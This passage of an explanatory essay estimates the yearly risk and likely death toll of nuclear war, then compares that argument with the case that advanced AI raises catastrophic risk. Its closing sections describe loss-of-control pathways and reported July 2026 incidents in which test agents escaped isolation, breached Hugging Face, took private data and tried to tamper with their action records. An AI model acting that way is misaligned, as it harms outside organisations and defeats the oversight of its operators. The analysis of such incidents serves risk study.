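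Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, prefers a simpler argument. He thinks 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving 60 years at that rate is less than one in 500. He thinks 0.1% seems too low, because it would mean the world could continue with current policies for about a thousand years before a full-scale war. He therefore estimates about 1%, meaning anywhere from 0.3% to 3%. The upper limit follows from the absence of nuclear war since 1945, but that absence is also consistent with a risk of 0.1%, so the lower limit rests on intuition. Hellman reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he informally asked share this intuition.

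### Working backwards from the war

Hellman's chain follows one route to war, while a fault tree covers several. The analyst starts with nuclear war and works backwards, first separating wars that a government starts on purpose from wars that it starts because it wrongly believes it is under attack. The analyst then divides each branch into the events that would have to come first, and uses past incidents to estimate how often the early ones happen. The Cuban crisis provides evidence for one branch and the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983 for another.

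The yearly risk of nuclear war from false alarms is roughly the number of serious alarms a year multiplied by the chance that leaders believe one and launch. The United States held four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or about 2.7 a year. At that rate, false alarms alone would produce a risk of 1% a year if leaders launched after about one conference in 270. The historical record gives a fair idea of how often serious alarms happen, but almost no idea of how likely leaders are to launch because of one. That chance could be one in 270 or one in 270,000, and it would be higher during a crisis.

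The political scientist Andrew Bennett thinks a fuller record of close calls could help establish a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war.

### Asking experts and forecasters

The alternative is to ask people who study the subject. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They asked how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% in a separate sample of 401 members of the American public.

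A quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more. Participants who gave high figures pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of the weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low figures pointed to the long record of deterrence, and some thought killing 10 million people would require an extensive attack on major cities. Few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

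Earlier surveys asked about different events. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists how likely a nuclear attack, including a terrorist one, was anywhere in the world in the next ten years. The median answer was 20%, and individual answers ran from 0 to 100%. Only 18 people chose the most popular range, 1–9%, so, as Scouras points out, most of the specialists must have been wrong, whichever range was right.

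In 2015 the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) asked 50 national security experts how likely a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War was, which is close to the threshold for a catastrophic war. Williams and colleagues report the result both as 5% over 25 years and as 6.8% by 2030. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth, about 800 million people, by 2100. The 12 nuclear experts gave 8% and the 88 superforecasters gave 4%.

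In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), estimated the risk of great-power war, whether or not it involved nuclear weapons. He gave about a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100, about 10% for a war deadlier than the Second World War, and 0.1% to 1% for one that causes extinction. In the formula for catastrophic war, these estimates make *W* about 0.5% a year and imply a roughly 29% chance that a great-power war would pass the Second World War's death toll. Clare stresses that he is not an expert on conflict and expects to revise his numbers.

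| Estimate | Event | Probability given | Per year, if constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | | 0.3–3% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
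| PS21, 2015 | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% in 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.2–0.45% |
| poppinfresh | Great-power war deadlier than the Second World War | 10% by 2100 | 0.13% |
| Tournament, nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |

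The two groups of superforecasters estimated about the same yearly risk of 10 million deaths as of 800 million, although the first must be at least as likely. Differences of that size between surveys are therefore probably noise. Ruhl cites the researcher Luisa Rodriguez, who averaged several estimates and got a yearly risk of 1.1% for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. Averaging does not help much when the estimates rely on the same limited evidence.

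The table is still relevant to whether the bomb made catastrophic war more likely. For a war deadlier than the Second World War, the estimates range from about 0.1% to 0.5% a year. Clauset's constant-risk model implies about 0.6% for a war with that many battle deaths. If the forecasters are right, such wars are now somewhat less likely than the record since 1823 suggests, whatever the cause. For a war that kills 800 million people, the estimates range from 0.05% to 0.11% a year, and without nuclear weapons that risk would be close to zero.

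### Why the estimates differ so much

In 2024 James Acton and other researchers ran three workshops on escalation, which Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes.

Thirty-six experts and forecasters judged fictional crises set in 2029, each starting with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation at each of five steps: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by America's adversary, nuclear use in the region by the adversary, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

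Small disagreements about the chance of each step multiply. Across five steps, giving each a 10% chance puts the whole sequence at one in 100,000, while giving each 1% puts it at one in ten billion. For one crisis with China, the highest and lowest estimates of the chance of a strike on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Nuclear specialists gave neither higher nor lower estimates than the others.

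The participants agreed more about what would follow the first nuclear explosion. In about two-thirds of their answers, they rated the war most likely to stop after the adversary's first use, less likely to go on to American use, and least likely to reach an American state. If those answers are right, most nuclear wars would fall well short of catastrophe, and *D* is far below one. But nobody has any experience to check this against, and a minority expected the opposite.

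### What has changed since 2025

All the estimates in the table predate the end of New START in February 2026. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each side inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same.

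Both countries have usable warheads in storage and could load some onto existing missiles. Doing so would mainly raise *D*, because a war would start with more weapons ready to fire. The loss of inspections could also raise *W* and *N*, since planners who can't see the other side's forces tend to assume the worst. China has never accepted a numerical limit. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed also expected little from other treaties, giving a median chance of 6.5% that the treaty banning nuclear tests would be ratified and 5% that governments would sign one ending the production of material for weapons.

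Estimates of the risk during wars are harder to check. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, that is a rise from about 1% a year to 17%. The war went on for at least three more years without nuclear use, but the chance of surviving three such games is 58%, so this is only weak evidence against his estimate. American intelligence at the time gave him some support. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, it saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Ukraine never encircled them, so nobody can check that figure.

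Williams and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters about several possible conflicts. The median expert saw a 20% chance that fighting between India and Pakistan would kill at least 500 people before 2030, and thought such fighting would raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe by about 40%. The median superforecaster thought it would make no difference. The two countries fought in May 2025, after these forecasts, but the fighting appears to have killed fewer than 500 people. The experts also gave Iran a 25% chance of acquiring a nuclear weapon by 2030, which they thought would raise the risk by half. The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 could have lowered that chance by destroying equipment, or raised it by giving Iran a stronger reason to build a bomb.

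Taiwan matters most in these answers. The median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan before 2030, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3. Taken literally, these figures put more than half of the risk they estimated in futures where China invades. Yet when asked which rivalry would cause a catastrophe, the same experts spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries.

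### How a small risk adds up

A low yearly risk can still become a high risk over a lifetime. If the risk is *p* every year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% a year, the chance of nuclear war over a century is 63%. At 0.1% a year, it is just under 10%. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* uses air travel to show how repeated risks accumulate: a passenger who takes 100 flights, each with a 1% chance of a serious delay, will probably suffer at least one. Its own figure for the yearly nuclear risk, 0.092%, comes to about 9% over a century.

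People who are unsure of the yearly risk should expect a lower chance of war over a century than their average estimate suggests, because further increases in yearly risk add less and less to the chance of at least one war. If someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the average is 1%. The chance of war within a century is about 10% at the lower risk and 85% at the higher one, which averages to about 47%. A risk known to be 1% a year would give 63%. A pooled estimate of 1% a year therefore doesn't justify saying that war this century is more likely than not.

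However, if the yearly risk of nuclear war stays constant and above zero, war becomes nearly certain over a long enough period. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that nuclear war is inevitable.

### The predictions of Russell and Snow

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end in one of three ways: human life would end, civilisation would collapse after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would control all the major weapons of war. None of these happened. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow predicted disaster within ten years. Mueller (2018) reports that Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off, while Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, wrote that Snow called nuclear war itself "a mathematical certainty". These are different predictions,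 since a weapon can explode by accident without starting a war, but neither came true.

The record doesn't support Mueller's conclusion that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or the alarmists overstated the risks. Snow's mistake was to overestimate the yearly risk. For nuclear war to be 99% likely within ten years, the yearly risk would have to be about 37%, and the years since 1960 refute a figure that high. But they don't refute a yearly risk of 1%, which would have given the world an about even chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war.

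Nye made a different objection in The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022). Supporters of abolition often compare the yearly risk to flipping a coin, which will eventually come up heads if people keep flipping it. Nye replied that human choices are more like loaded dice, because one throw can change the odds on the next. He thought war was less likely in 1963 because the higher risk in 1962 had frightened leaders into being more careful.

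This is a good reason to doubt that the risk is constant, but dependence between years is not enough to avoid eventual war. If *p*₁ is the risk in the first year, *p*₂ the risk in the second year given no war in the first, and so on, then the chance of avoiding war for *n* years is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

This holds even when each year's risk depends on what came before. If fear of war fades after each crisis and the risk climbs back, as it seems to have done between 1963 and 1983, war still becomes nearly certain in the long run. Avoiding that requires the risk to keep falling towards zero.

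Hellman agrees that the risk varied greatly in the past, but he assumes a constant risk because nobody can tell when the next dangerous period will come. This assumption is reasonable for the next few decades, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the next thousand years, over which the weapons, the governments and the reasons for fighting could all change.

### A risk that falls fast enough

If the risk is 1% this year and declines smoothly, halving every 25 years, the chance of nuclear war over all future time is only about 31%, and about 29 points of that fall in the first hundred years. Nye quotes a more optimistic example from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 20% each year, the total for all time is 5%.

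A slower decline may not prevent war from becoming certain eventually. If the yearly risk halves in 25 years, then takes 50 more years to halve again, 100 more to halve a third time, and so on, it keeps falling forever but still adds up to certainty. War is also certain eventually if the risk falls quickly but then stops at a floor above zero. If the floor is low enough, though, that certainty matters little in practice. At 0.01% a year, war doesn't become more likely than not for about 6,900 years.

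At Garwin's rate, the risk would fall almost tenfold in ten years. No proposal in the survey by Williams and colleagues comes close to that. The median expert thought that six policies together would halve the risk. These include a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and reviews of how a launch could happen by mistake. For each policy, the experts' median estimate of its chance of being carried out was 20% or lower. To keep halving the risk every 25 years, governments would have to find another equally effective set of measures by 2076, and another by 2101.

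## How much deadlier nuclear weapons made the worst war

A yearly risk of 0.1% is far more serious for a war that kills 2 billion people than for one that kills 50 million. In a nuclear war, explosions, fires and radiation would kill people in and around the targets, most of them within weeks. Hunger could then kill people anywhere, including in countries that stayed out of the war.

### Blast, fire and fallout

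In 2022 a team of climate, crop and fishery modellers estimated the toll of six hypothetical wars, each lasting a week. Five were between India and Pakistan. In the sixth, 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain.

| War | Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot in the upper atmosphere (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
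|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| Great powers | 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

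The smallest war kills about 270,000 people per warhead. The largest kills only about 82,000 per warhead, even though each one is almost seven times as powerful, because an attacker with thousands of warheads soon runs out of big, crowded cities to hit.

Fallout would add to the direct deaths in the table, which come from the explosions. A bomb that explodes near the ground throws up debris that returns as radioactive dust, much of it within 24 hours. Ruhl recounts that in 1954 ash from an American test poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The number of deaths would depend on the wind and on whether people could shelter or leave. A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which might cause minor electrical faults or bring down a whole country's power grid. Scouras thinks so much is unknown that analysts can estimate only a minimum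 for the total harm.

Even the largest war in the table directly kills far fewer than a billion people, so whether a war fought with today's arsenals would kill a billion people depends mostly on famine.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat starts fires, and damage from the blast adds to them. If there is enough fuel, these fires can merge into a firestorm, which draws in air from all sides and sends up a tall column of smoke. The smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight.

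Rain and contact with the ground soon remove soot from the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Above roughly 12 kilometres, in the stratosphere, there is almost no rain and the air mixes very little vertically, so soot can stay for years. Alan Robock and colleagues, in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), found that sunlight could heat the smoke and make it rise. They calculated that 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, with less than 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's arsenals at the time, would cool the planet for years. This cooling, with the crop failures it causes, is known as nuclear winter.

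Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 showed that smoke can lift itself this way. Their smoke rose high into the stratosphere and travelled around the world for months. But those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 as much as the smallest war in the table.

In the 2022 models, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C after the smallest war and 14.8°C after the largest. The planet as a whole was only about 5°C colder in the last ice age. Crops also get less light and rain, and ripen late or not at all. Calories from the main crops fall by 7% over the first five years after the smallest war, a larger drop than any since records began in 1961. After the largest war, they fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing cannot fill the gap, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

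If a war between India and Pakistan produced 27 million tonnes of soot, the largest food losses would be far from the fighting. Calories from crops and fish would fall by 30% to 86% in China, Russia, the United States, France, Britain and North Korea. In India and Pakistan, the soot alone would reduce them by less than 10%, because cooling does more damage in places that are already cold.

The number of people who starve also depends on what governments do. The modellers assumed that stored food would run out in the first year and that all international food trade would stop. Each country would feed as many people as it could on 1,911 calories a day, and everyone else would get nothing. Half the grain that normally feeds livestock would go to people.

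A war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people, but in principle nobody would starve if countries shared food equally, households wasted none and people ate all the crops now fed to animals. Even without a war, if trade stopped and farmers fed their livestock as usual, there would be enough food in the model for only 94.8% of people, leaving about 350 million without food, more than in the smallest war. Sharing could not save most people after the largest war, because the world would have less than 30% of its normal calories.

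The modellers left out some factors that would worsen the famine, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser and crop damage from ultraviolet light. They also left out some that would ease it, including hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight.

### How much soot would rise

The strongest objections concern the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes the disagreement to differences in how much soot research groups put into their climate models and what kind of fire they expect.

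In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from the war with 100 Hiroshima-size bombs instead of assuming that the soot would rise. They modelled the fireball, the spread of the fire and the smoke. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority never rose above weather systems. The cooling was much smaller than earlier studies had found and lasted no more than five years. When they started the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got roughly the same results as the earlier studies. For this war, then, the two sides disagree mainly about how much soot reaches that height.

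Robock and colleagues replied that the simulated fires had too little fuel and too much wind, that the simulation was too short, and that it left out the heat released when clouds form, which would push smoke higher. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended its wind speeds and run length. It agreed that the effect of clouds needed more research. It conceded that its fire had not become a firestorm, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. That argument doesn't obviously apply to American suburbs, where most houses have wooden frames.

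A team at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons design laboratory, found that either side could be right, depending on how much fuel burned. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), simulated fires that burned 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre had no effect on the average global climate, because the soot soon left the air. At 160 kilograms per square metre, with 100 firestorms burning at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface. The effect on sunlight lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations.

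History cannot settle the matter, because the Second World War included only a few firestorms and any cooling they caused would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variations in the weather. Scouras adds that critics suspect some nuclear-winter researchers of antinuclear bias, and a weapons laboratory has an obvious interest of its own. Suspecting either side of bias doesn't help determine how high the soot would rise.

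### The National Academies' review

The US Congress asked the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence. The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), includes no modelling of its own, leaves out fallout and gives no death tolls. It concludes that scientists understand fairly well how the climate would respond to soot, but know much less about what would burn and how people would react. The uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the famine. According to the report, reasonable assumptions about the smoke can lead to vastly different outcomes even for the same war.

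The committee also thought some earlier studies had imagined wars that were too large. It thought a country would more plausibly use about half its stockpile than all of it, and expected a military strategy to favour targets outside cities. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads. The table's largest war between India and Pakistan uses 500, although the two countries had about 360 between them in January 2026.

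In a rough calculation, these choices change the amount of soot by a factor of 20. At the same ratio of soot to warheads as in the great-power war, 2,000 warheads on cities would produce about 68 million tonnes of soot. If half of the warheads instead hit targets with little to burn, and only a tenth of the remaining soot rose high enough, the total would be 3.4 million tonnes, less than in the smallest war in the table.

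The National Academies nevertheless said the available evidence indicates that even a regional nuclear war would cause substantial cooling. That is hard to reconcile with the Livermore result for cities with little fuel. So a regional war might cause a global famine, and a large war on cities probably would, since it would also wreck several of the countries that export the most grain.

According to Scouras, the US Defense Department does not consider nuclear winter in its planning. The department argues that the prospect of nuclear winter helps deterrence by making nuclear war more horrific, but it can deter only leaders who believe nuclear winter could happen.

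### A third world war without the bomb

A conventional world war today might kill more people than the last one did. The Second World War killed about 2% of a world population of roughly 2.3 billion, and the same share today would be around 180 million. The essay in Quillette suggested more than 90 million. Modern cities depend on electricity, pumped water and food from far away, so attacks on these systems could kill many people far from the fighting. But accurate missiles can now destroy a factory without burning down the district around it, which is what bombers did in 1945.

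Whichever figure is closer, a conventional war would kill slowly, as Jervis pointed out. The Second World War killed about 23,000 people a day on average, and at that rate a war would take about 120 years to kill a billion. The largest nuclear war in the table kills about 51 million people a day for a week. Armies could not easily kill a billion people with shells and bombs, but a conventional war could still cause that many deaths if trade and farming collapsed worldwide or if someone released a biological weapon.

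### Rarer wars, more deaths

This example uses invented numbers to show how rarer wars and higher death tolls combine. Suppose that without the bomb, a great war would happen every 60 years on average and kill 50 million people. With the bomb, a great war happens every 400 years on average and kills 2 billion.

| | Without the bomb | With the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between great wars | 60 years | 400 years |
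| Deaths in each war | 50 million | 2 billion |
| Average deaths per year | 0.83 million | 5 million |
| Chance per century of a war killing at least 50 million | 81% | 22% |
| Chance per century of a war killing at least a billion | close to zero | 22% |

In this example, the bomb makes war almost seven times rarer and still multiplies the average number of deaths by six. To find the break-even point, let *r*₀ and *d*₀ be the yearly chance of a great war without the bomb and the deaths in it, and let *r*₁ and *d*₁ be the same quantities with the bomb. The bomb reduces average deaths only if *r*₁ × *d*₁ is less than *r*₀ × *d*₀, which means

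*r*₀ / *r*₁ > *d*₁ / *d*₀

If the war is 40 times deadlier, it must be more than 40 times rarer. With these numbers, it would have to happen less often than once every 2,400 years.

In this example, the chance of a war that kills at least 50 million people falls by almost three-quarters, but the chance of one that kills at least a billion rises from almost nothing to more than one in five. Whether the bomb made catastrophe more or less likely in this table depends on how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

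The result depends heavily on the death tolls. If there were no nuclear winter and the nuclear war killed 400 million people, the break-even point would be one war in 480 years, and the example would come close to it. If the war killed 5 billion, the break-even point would be one in 6,000 years. Nuclear weapons would compare better if the conventional war were deadlier. With 180 million deaths in the conventional war and 400 million in the nuclear one, average yearly deaths would fall from 3 million without nuclear weapons to 1 million with them.

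Not every great war in a nuclear-armed world has to turn nuclear, either. Suppose the bomb makes great wars ten times rarer, and those that stay conventional still kill 50 million. If a share *N* of them turn nuclear and kill 2 billion, the average toll per war, in millions, is

*N* × 2,000 + (1 − *N*) × 50

Because wars are a tenth as frequent, the bomb reduces average deaths if this toll is below 500 million, which requires *N* to be below about 23%.

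Averages may also understate the harm of a very large war. Countries ruined by a war that kills 50 million can get food, money and skilled people from the rest of the world, as Western Europe did after 1945. After a war that kills 2 billion, there might be nobody able to help. Ruhl argues that larger nuclear wars could be disproportionately worse, both for people alive now and for later generations. If so, a war 40 times deadlier would have to be more than 40 times rarer for the expected harm to be no greater.

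The record of war deaths can hide such a trade. The US Defense Department's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included a chart in which war had killed a smaller share of humanity since 1945 than in any earlier period back to 1600. Scouras reports an analysis that found the chart fatally flawed, partly because its bars covered periods of different lengths and its data came from incompatible sources. On a corrected chart, deaths since the Second World War were comparable to those in many earlier periods. But even a perfect chart could mislead. In the invented example, the chance of no nuclear war in 81 years is 82%, so the chart would probably make the bomb look like a great success even though it had made average deaths six times higher.

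### Why the trade is hard to undo

A leader who wants peace for the next few years may prefer to keep the bomb even if it raises average deaths. In the example, a leader who serves five years has about an 8% chance of facing a great war without the bomb and about 1.2% with it. The leader and the voters get the extra safety now. Most of the expected deaths are among people who live later, many of them in countries that never chose to have the weapons. The next leader faces the same choice with the same odds, and each year without a great war seems to confirm that keeping the weapons was right.

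Public opinion puts little pressure on leaders to choose differently. Surveys during and since the Cold War have found that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war could well kill them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. In 1986 the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues suggested that people saw nuclear war as a distant worry they could do nothing about, while unemployment and inflation were immediate problems.

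The best time to avoid the trade was probably before countries built their defences around nuclear weapons. In the 1940s leading scientists called for international control of atomic energy, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people agreed on the danger, alliances and armies depended on the bomb. A country that gives up the bomb alone loses its protection while its rivals keep theirs.

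Governments can still give up nuclear weapons or cut their arsenals. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990, when it no longer felt threatened by its neighbours. Washington and Moscow scrapped tens of thousands of warheads without giving up deterrence, which probably reduced the toll of the worst possible war. Further cuts might not reduce that toll in proportion, because if the soot rises as the 2022 team assumed, 250 small warheads would be enough to leave more than 900 million people without food.

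## The case that AI raises the risk of catastrophe in the same way

Nuclear deterrence became hard to undo because governments had built their defences around it before most people agreed on the danger. Some researchers fear that companies and governments are coming to depend on advanced AI in the same way. Their argument has the same structure as the one against nuclear weapons, and critics dispute the same step in both.

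### The argument in steps

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI, through misuse, loss of control or war, kills people on the scale of a catastrophic war or worse. The argument that AI makes catastrophe more likely runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI opens ways to kill tens of millions of people that did not exist before.
2. At least one of them has a probability too high to ignore.
3. AI does not reduce other catastrophic risks by enough to make up for this.
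4. The total probability of catastrophe therefore rises.
5. Every one of these paths passes through human decisions and safeguards, so catastrophe is not inevitable.

The case against nuclear weapons follows the same steps. Hardly anyone disputes the first, and the near misses are evidence for the second. Waltz rejected the third because he thought nuclear weapons prevented far more war than they were likely to cause. Someone could likewise accept that AI is dangerous and still think it makes the world safer overall.

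Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology often only point out similarities. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens the two because both can do irreversible harm worldwide and both have peaceful and hostile uses. These similarities are a reason to look for ways AI could cause disaster, but they don't show how likely disaster is.

The second step needs an account of how a disaster would happen, and few exist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that warnings about extinction are mostly vague and rarely describe how today's systems could become a catastrophic threat. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists four sources of danger: malicious use, races between companies or armies, careless organisations, and AI systems that escape control. Races and carelessness do much of their harm by making misuse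 and loss of control more likely, so those are the two paths to examine.

### Misuse

Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic. It needs an AI system that will help, the materials and laboratory skill to make a pathogen, and an outbreak that spreads faster than governments can contain it. Different people can stop the group at each stage. The AI developer decides whether the system refuses dangerous requests and whether to publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Publishing them would let anyone run and modify the system. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers. Police may find the group, and health authorities may detect the outbreak early enough to contain it.

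Lack of skill has been a serious obstacle in the past. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Some people fear that AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks.

Defenders would have AI too, but it might help them less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. But a virus then copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. A model that is good at biology might also arrive before anyone has adequate safeguards against its misuse.

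Developers have published policies that set thresholds for this danger. If a model's capabilities reach a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards before releasing it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no definitive evidence that the system had crossed its threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, noted that several developers had taken such precautions in 2025.

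Being unable to rule something out is much weaker than showing it. These thresholds also concern only one stage of the path, the help a model might give, and the companies judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. The thresholds are good evidence that developers take the path seriously, but poor evidence of how often anyone would complete it. No group is publicly known to have killed people on anything like this scale with AI's help.

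A cyberattack would need more steps than a pandemic to kill as many people. Attackers would have to shut down power, water or food distribution in several countries and keep them down for weeks while engineers tried to restore them. Operators can make this harder by repairing flaws, keeping manual controls and disconnecting critical equipment from the internet. Chan and colleagues think attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI in largely digital fields, so defenders have a better chance than in biology. A small water company that rarely updates its software would benefit less from this. Even so, it is harder to imagine a cyberattack killing 50 million people than a pandemic doing so, unless the attack starts a war.

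### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reasons for expecting this unless developers take great care. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a more capable system need not have better ones. A simple, pointless goal is also easier to program than a complicated one such as human flourishing. Finally, almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so systems with very different goals might all try to acquire resources at people's expense.

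McAleese also argues that nuclear history suggests safe versions of a technology take longer to build than harmful ones. The hydrogen bomb dates from the 1950s, but nobody has yet made controlled fusion generate electricity. Fission is a counterexample, because physicists in Chicago ran a controlled reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before the first fission bomb exploded.

He also argues that beneficial goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so a system with a random goal would very probably be harmful. But developers train systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, so the goals are not random. A more realistic worry is that a system learns to behave well in training and tests for reasons that no longer apply once it is in use.

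Several more things have to go wrong before that becomes a catastrophe:

- The developer's tests miss the problem.
- The developer gives the system access to something important, such as money, other companies' computers or the training of its successor.
- The system acts outside its instructions, and nobody notices in time.
- It keeps running after its operators try to shut it down, perhaps because copies exist on computers they do not control.
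- It has the means to kill tens of millions of people, and its goals lead it to do so.

Company managers control the early steps and can test a system longer, limit access to it or decline to deploy it. Later, the outcome depends more on data centre operators and governments, who would need a plan ready before the emergency.

The steps may not be independent, because a system able to deceive its testers might also be good at hiding its actions and avoiding shutdown. Giving each step a small probability and multiplying them as though they were independent would therefore be a mistake. If each of the five steps had an independent 30% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 0.24% chance. If the first step raised the chance of each later one to 80%, the sequence would have about a 12% chance. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be far lower.

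The false alarm of November 1979 ended quickly because satellites and radars gave independent evidence that no missiles were coming. Developers increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, but the checking systems may have the same faults they are supposed to catch. Chan and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a reliable way to check AI with AI. They add that recent systems have become harder to oversee, citing OpenAI's report on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

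### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but Chan and colleagues write that the agents communicated with each other, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They obtained private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. METR, a research group that investigated the attack with Redwood Research, found that about 700 agents took part.

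OpenAI says the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its own tests.

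The Hugging Face attack involved the middle steps on the path to loss of control. Agents acted outside their instructions, containment failed, and the operator took a week to find out. The later steps did not happen. OpenAI could still contain the agents once it knew about them, and nobody reported any deaths.

METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them. This is partly reassuring, because they were not trying to gain lasting power over anyone. But it also supports Bostrom's point that a narrow goal can lead a system to take things it has no right to. The agents had been given hacking problems, so the incident is weaker evidence about agents doing ordinary office work.

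The Hugging Face attack can be roughly compared with the nuclear near misses. Officers found the contradictions in the 1979 alarm within a minute, whereas OpenAI needed a week to trace the attack by its own agents. But a few bad decisions after the 1979 alarm could have killed hundreds of millions of people, and the agents had no means of killing on that scale. The attack is consistent with the *International AI Safety Report*, which had concluded five months earlier that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working without supervision.

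### AI that builds AI

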